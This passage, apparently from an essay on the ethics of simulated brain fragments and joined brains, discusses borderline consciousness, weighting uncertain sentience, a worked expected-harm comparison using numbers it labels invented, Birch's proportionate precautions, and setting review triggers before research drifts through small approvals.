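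This argument requires the system to work the same way throughout, so it doesn't apply to joining fragments, which changes how the system works at every step. Chalmers accepts that experience can fade when functioning also changes, as happens when people fall asleep. A simulated column also has no beliefs about its own experience, so it couldn't be mistaken about it in the way Joe is.

Chalmers's case against sudden changes is also weaker here. Attaching a part can abruptly change a circuit's behavior, much as PCI collapsed between two settings in Goldman's model, and experience might change just as abruptly. Chalmers notes that even very steep changes of this kind pass through intermediate values, so there could still be a brief stage of faint or borderline experience.

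Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests instead that it may be indeterminate whether Joe is having the original, vivid experience, but certain that he isn't having any other. Then he never has a pale pink experience that he mistakes for bright red. Mogensen also imagines someone writing a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over in ever fainter pencil. The writing eventually disappears without ever describing paler socks.

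If Mogensen's description also fits half-joined brains, one of them could be a borderline case of being in agony without ever being in mild pain. This matters for welfare because it is natural to assume that a borderline pain would be mild.

Mogensen's reply depends on the controversial assumption that parts of a conscious brain are conscious only as parts of a larger pattern of activity that binds them together. If true, this supports the component-first approach, since a patch of visual cortex running alone wouldn't have the visual experience it contributes to in a brain. Mogensen calls the need for this assumption the reply's greatest weakness and notes that Lamme's recurrent processing theory challenges the assumption.

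### Ignorance and vagueness call for different rules

If a sharp line exists but nobody can find it, it is sensible to estimate the probability that a system has crossed it. Better evidence could move that probability towards 0 or 1. If the system is a borderline case, no evidence will settle whether it has experience, and people have to decide how much borderline experience counts.

Giving borderline experience no moral weight would permit a laboratory to run any number of systems that fall just short of definite agony. Giving it full weight would make a system barely distinguishable from an unconscious one count as much as a mouse. Either rule creates a sudden jump in a series that was supposed to have none. A weight w that rises gradually from 0 to 1 avoids the jump, although nobody has a principled way to set it.

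Since researchers may not know whether a system is borderline, they need both a probability and a weight:

moral weight = P(definitely conscious) + w × P(borderline)

Suppose a half-joined brain has a 5% chance of being definitely conscious and a 30% chance of being borderline, and let w be the moral weight of a borderline case relative to a definite one. The brain's expected moral weight is then 5% of a definitely conscious brain's if w is 0, 20% if w is 0.5, and 35% if w is 1. The choice of w alone can change the result sevenfold, and we can't settle that choice by experiment.

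The distinction also matters for identical copies. If they may or may not be conscious, running them is a gamble, because either all of them are conscious or none are. If each of a million copies is certainly borderline, with a thousandth of the moral weight of a conscious animal, then hurting them all is certainly as bad as hurting a thousand conscious animals to the same extent.

### A million columns against one joined brain

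To compare projects, one can multiply the chance of sentience by the other things that affect the amount of suffering:

expected harm = P × I × T × S × N

P is the probability that the system is sentient, and I is how intense its suffering would be, where 1 is the worst pain a mouse can feel. T is the computer time for each run, S is the speed relative to a living brain, and N is the number of runs. T × S is the simulated time, assumed to equal how long the experience would last for the subject. All the numbers in the table are invented.

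| | Simulated column | Joined mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sentience, P | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Intensity, I | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Computer time per run, T | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Speed, S | 10 times natural speed | One-tenth of natural speed |
| Number of runs, N | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Expected harm, in hours of the worst pain | 1 | 0.1 |

One run of the joined brain is 100,000 times as worrying as one run of the column, so the column runs together become the bigger problem after 100,000 runs. A thousand machines could finish that many in ten hours and the full million in about four days.

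This result is sensitive to the column's assumed chance of sentience. If that chance were one in a million, the column's expected harm would fall to 0.01, a tenth of the joined brain's. An error that large is quite possible. When Chandaria and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their estimate of the probability that current language models are conscious, it ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8.

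Intensity is even harder to estimate. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, warn against assuming that the worst state of one kind of subject is as bad as the worst state of another. They also argue that rough comparisons can be better than none, and suggest checking whether plausible mistakes would change the decision, as they would in this example.

Even the count, N, is debatable. Nick Bostrom has argued that running the same brain twice produces twice as much experience, but someone who disagreed might count a million identical runs as one. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) question whether subjects always come in whole numbers. Two weakly connected columns might be neither clearly one subject nor clearly two.

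Many people would also object to letting tiny probabilities dominate a decision, which philosophers call fanaticism. However small the probability P is, a large enough N will outweigh any ordinary concern. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a one-in-a-trillion chance of sentience from a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, yet choosing one over the other changes the expected harm a thousandfold. A number that someone had more or less made up could lead a laboratory to neglect an animal that was probably suffering.

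The obvious remedy is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this can go wrong too. Suppose a laboratory tests a million different models, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of suffering. Each falls below a cut-off of one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one suffers is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Any cut-off should therefore apply to a whole research programme rather than to each run.

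### Sentience candidates and proportionate precautions

In the 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch proposes a way to act without multiplying such uncertain numbers. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the possibility that it is sentient is too realistic to ignore, and argues that precautions for a candidate should be proportionate to the risk. They should be acceptable in principle to people with different values, reduce the risk enough, go no further than necessary, and be consistent with how society treats similar risks. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to help judge what is proportionate, because experts on consciousness have no special authority over which sacrifices are worth making.

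With the numbers in the table, this approach gives a different answer from calculating expected harm. The joined brain would probably be a candidate. Reasonable precautions might include shorter runs, fewer repetitions and, following Sandberg's principle of analogy, at least the protection a living mouse would get. The column would probably not be a candidate, and running it a million times wouldn't make it one.

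That protects the laboratory from fanaticism, but if the column falls just short of being a candidate, a million runs of it get no more attention than one. Birch's second category, "investigation priorities", reduces this problem by covering systems that fall short but urgently need more research. A sensible compromise would be to use candidacy to decide which systems need precautions, use expected harm to compare systems roughly, and review any fragment a laboratory plans to run on a very large scale.

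### How small approvals add up

A committee that uses either method can still go wrong if it compares each proposal only with the last one it approved. Suppose it accepts any addition that raises the chance of sentience by no more than a fifth of its current value. Starting from one in 10,000, the chance after n additions could be as high as

P = 0.0001 × 1.2ⁿ

After 38 additions, that is just over 10%. The committee might well have rejected the final system if someone had proposed it at the start, but nobody asked it to consider the whole change. Refusing the 38th addition would also look arbitrary after the committee had accepted 37 similar ones.

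McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, expects researchers to keep combining organoids because more realistic assembloids make better models of disease. McKeown accepts that this will probably produce something able to suffer, and argues that research should continue even then because of the benefits to patients. Society should decide deliberately whether to accept that trade-off. It could otherwise accept it through a series of small approvals without anyone noticing.

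The remedy is to decide before a project starts which changes will trigger a new assessment. These could include a shift from sleep-like to wake-like responses, a large increase in the number of runs, and the addition of particular structures, such as those covered by Birch's brainstem rule. Because any list can miss something, the committee should also reassess the system after a fixed number of smaller changes. Each assessment should cover the whole system, as if nobody had approved any of it before.

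An emulation team should also consider where its project is heading. Under Birch's "run-ahead principle", precautions against creating sentient AI should allow for credible future developments as well as current technology. That means discussing the arousal system while still working on the cortex.

Triggers don't have to match a sharp line in nature. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Embryos develop continuously, but many countries adopted the limit, and researchers could follow it easily. For decades it barely restricted their work, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. By 2016 two teams had reached 12 or 13 days, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the limit from its list of prohibited activities. The change may have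 been justified, but it came just as the limit began to restrict what researchers could do. A laboratory that sets triggers for an emulation should therefore write down, well before it reaches them, what evidence would justify moving them.
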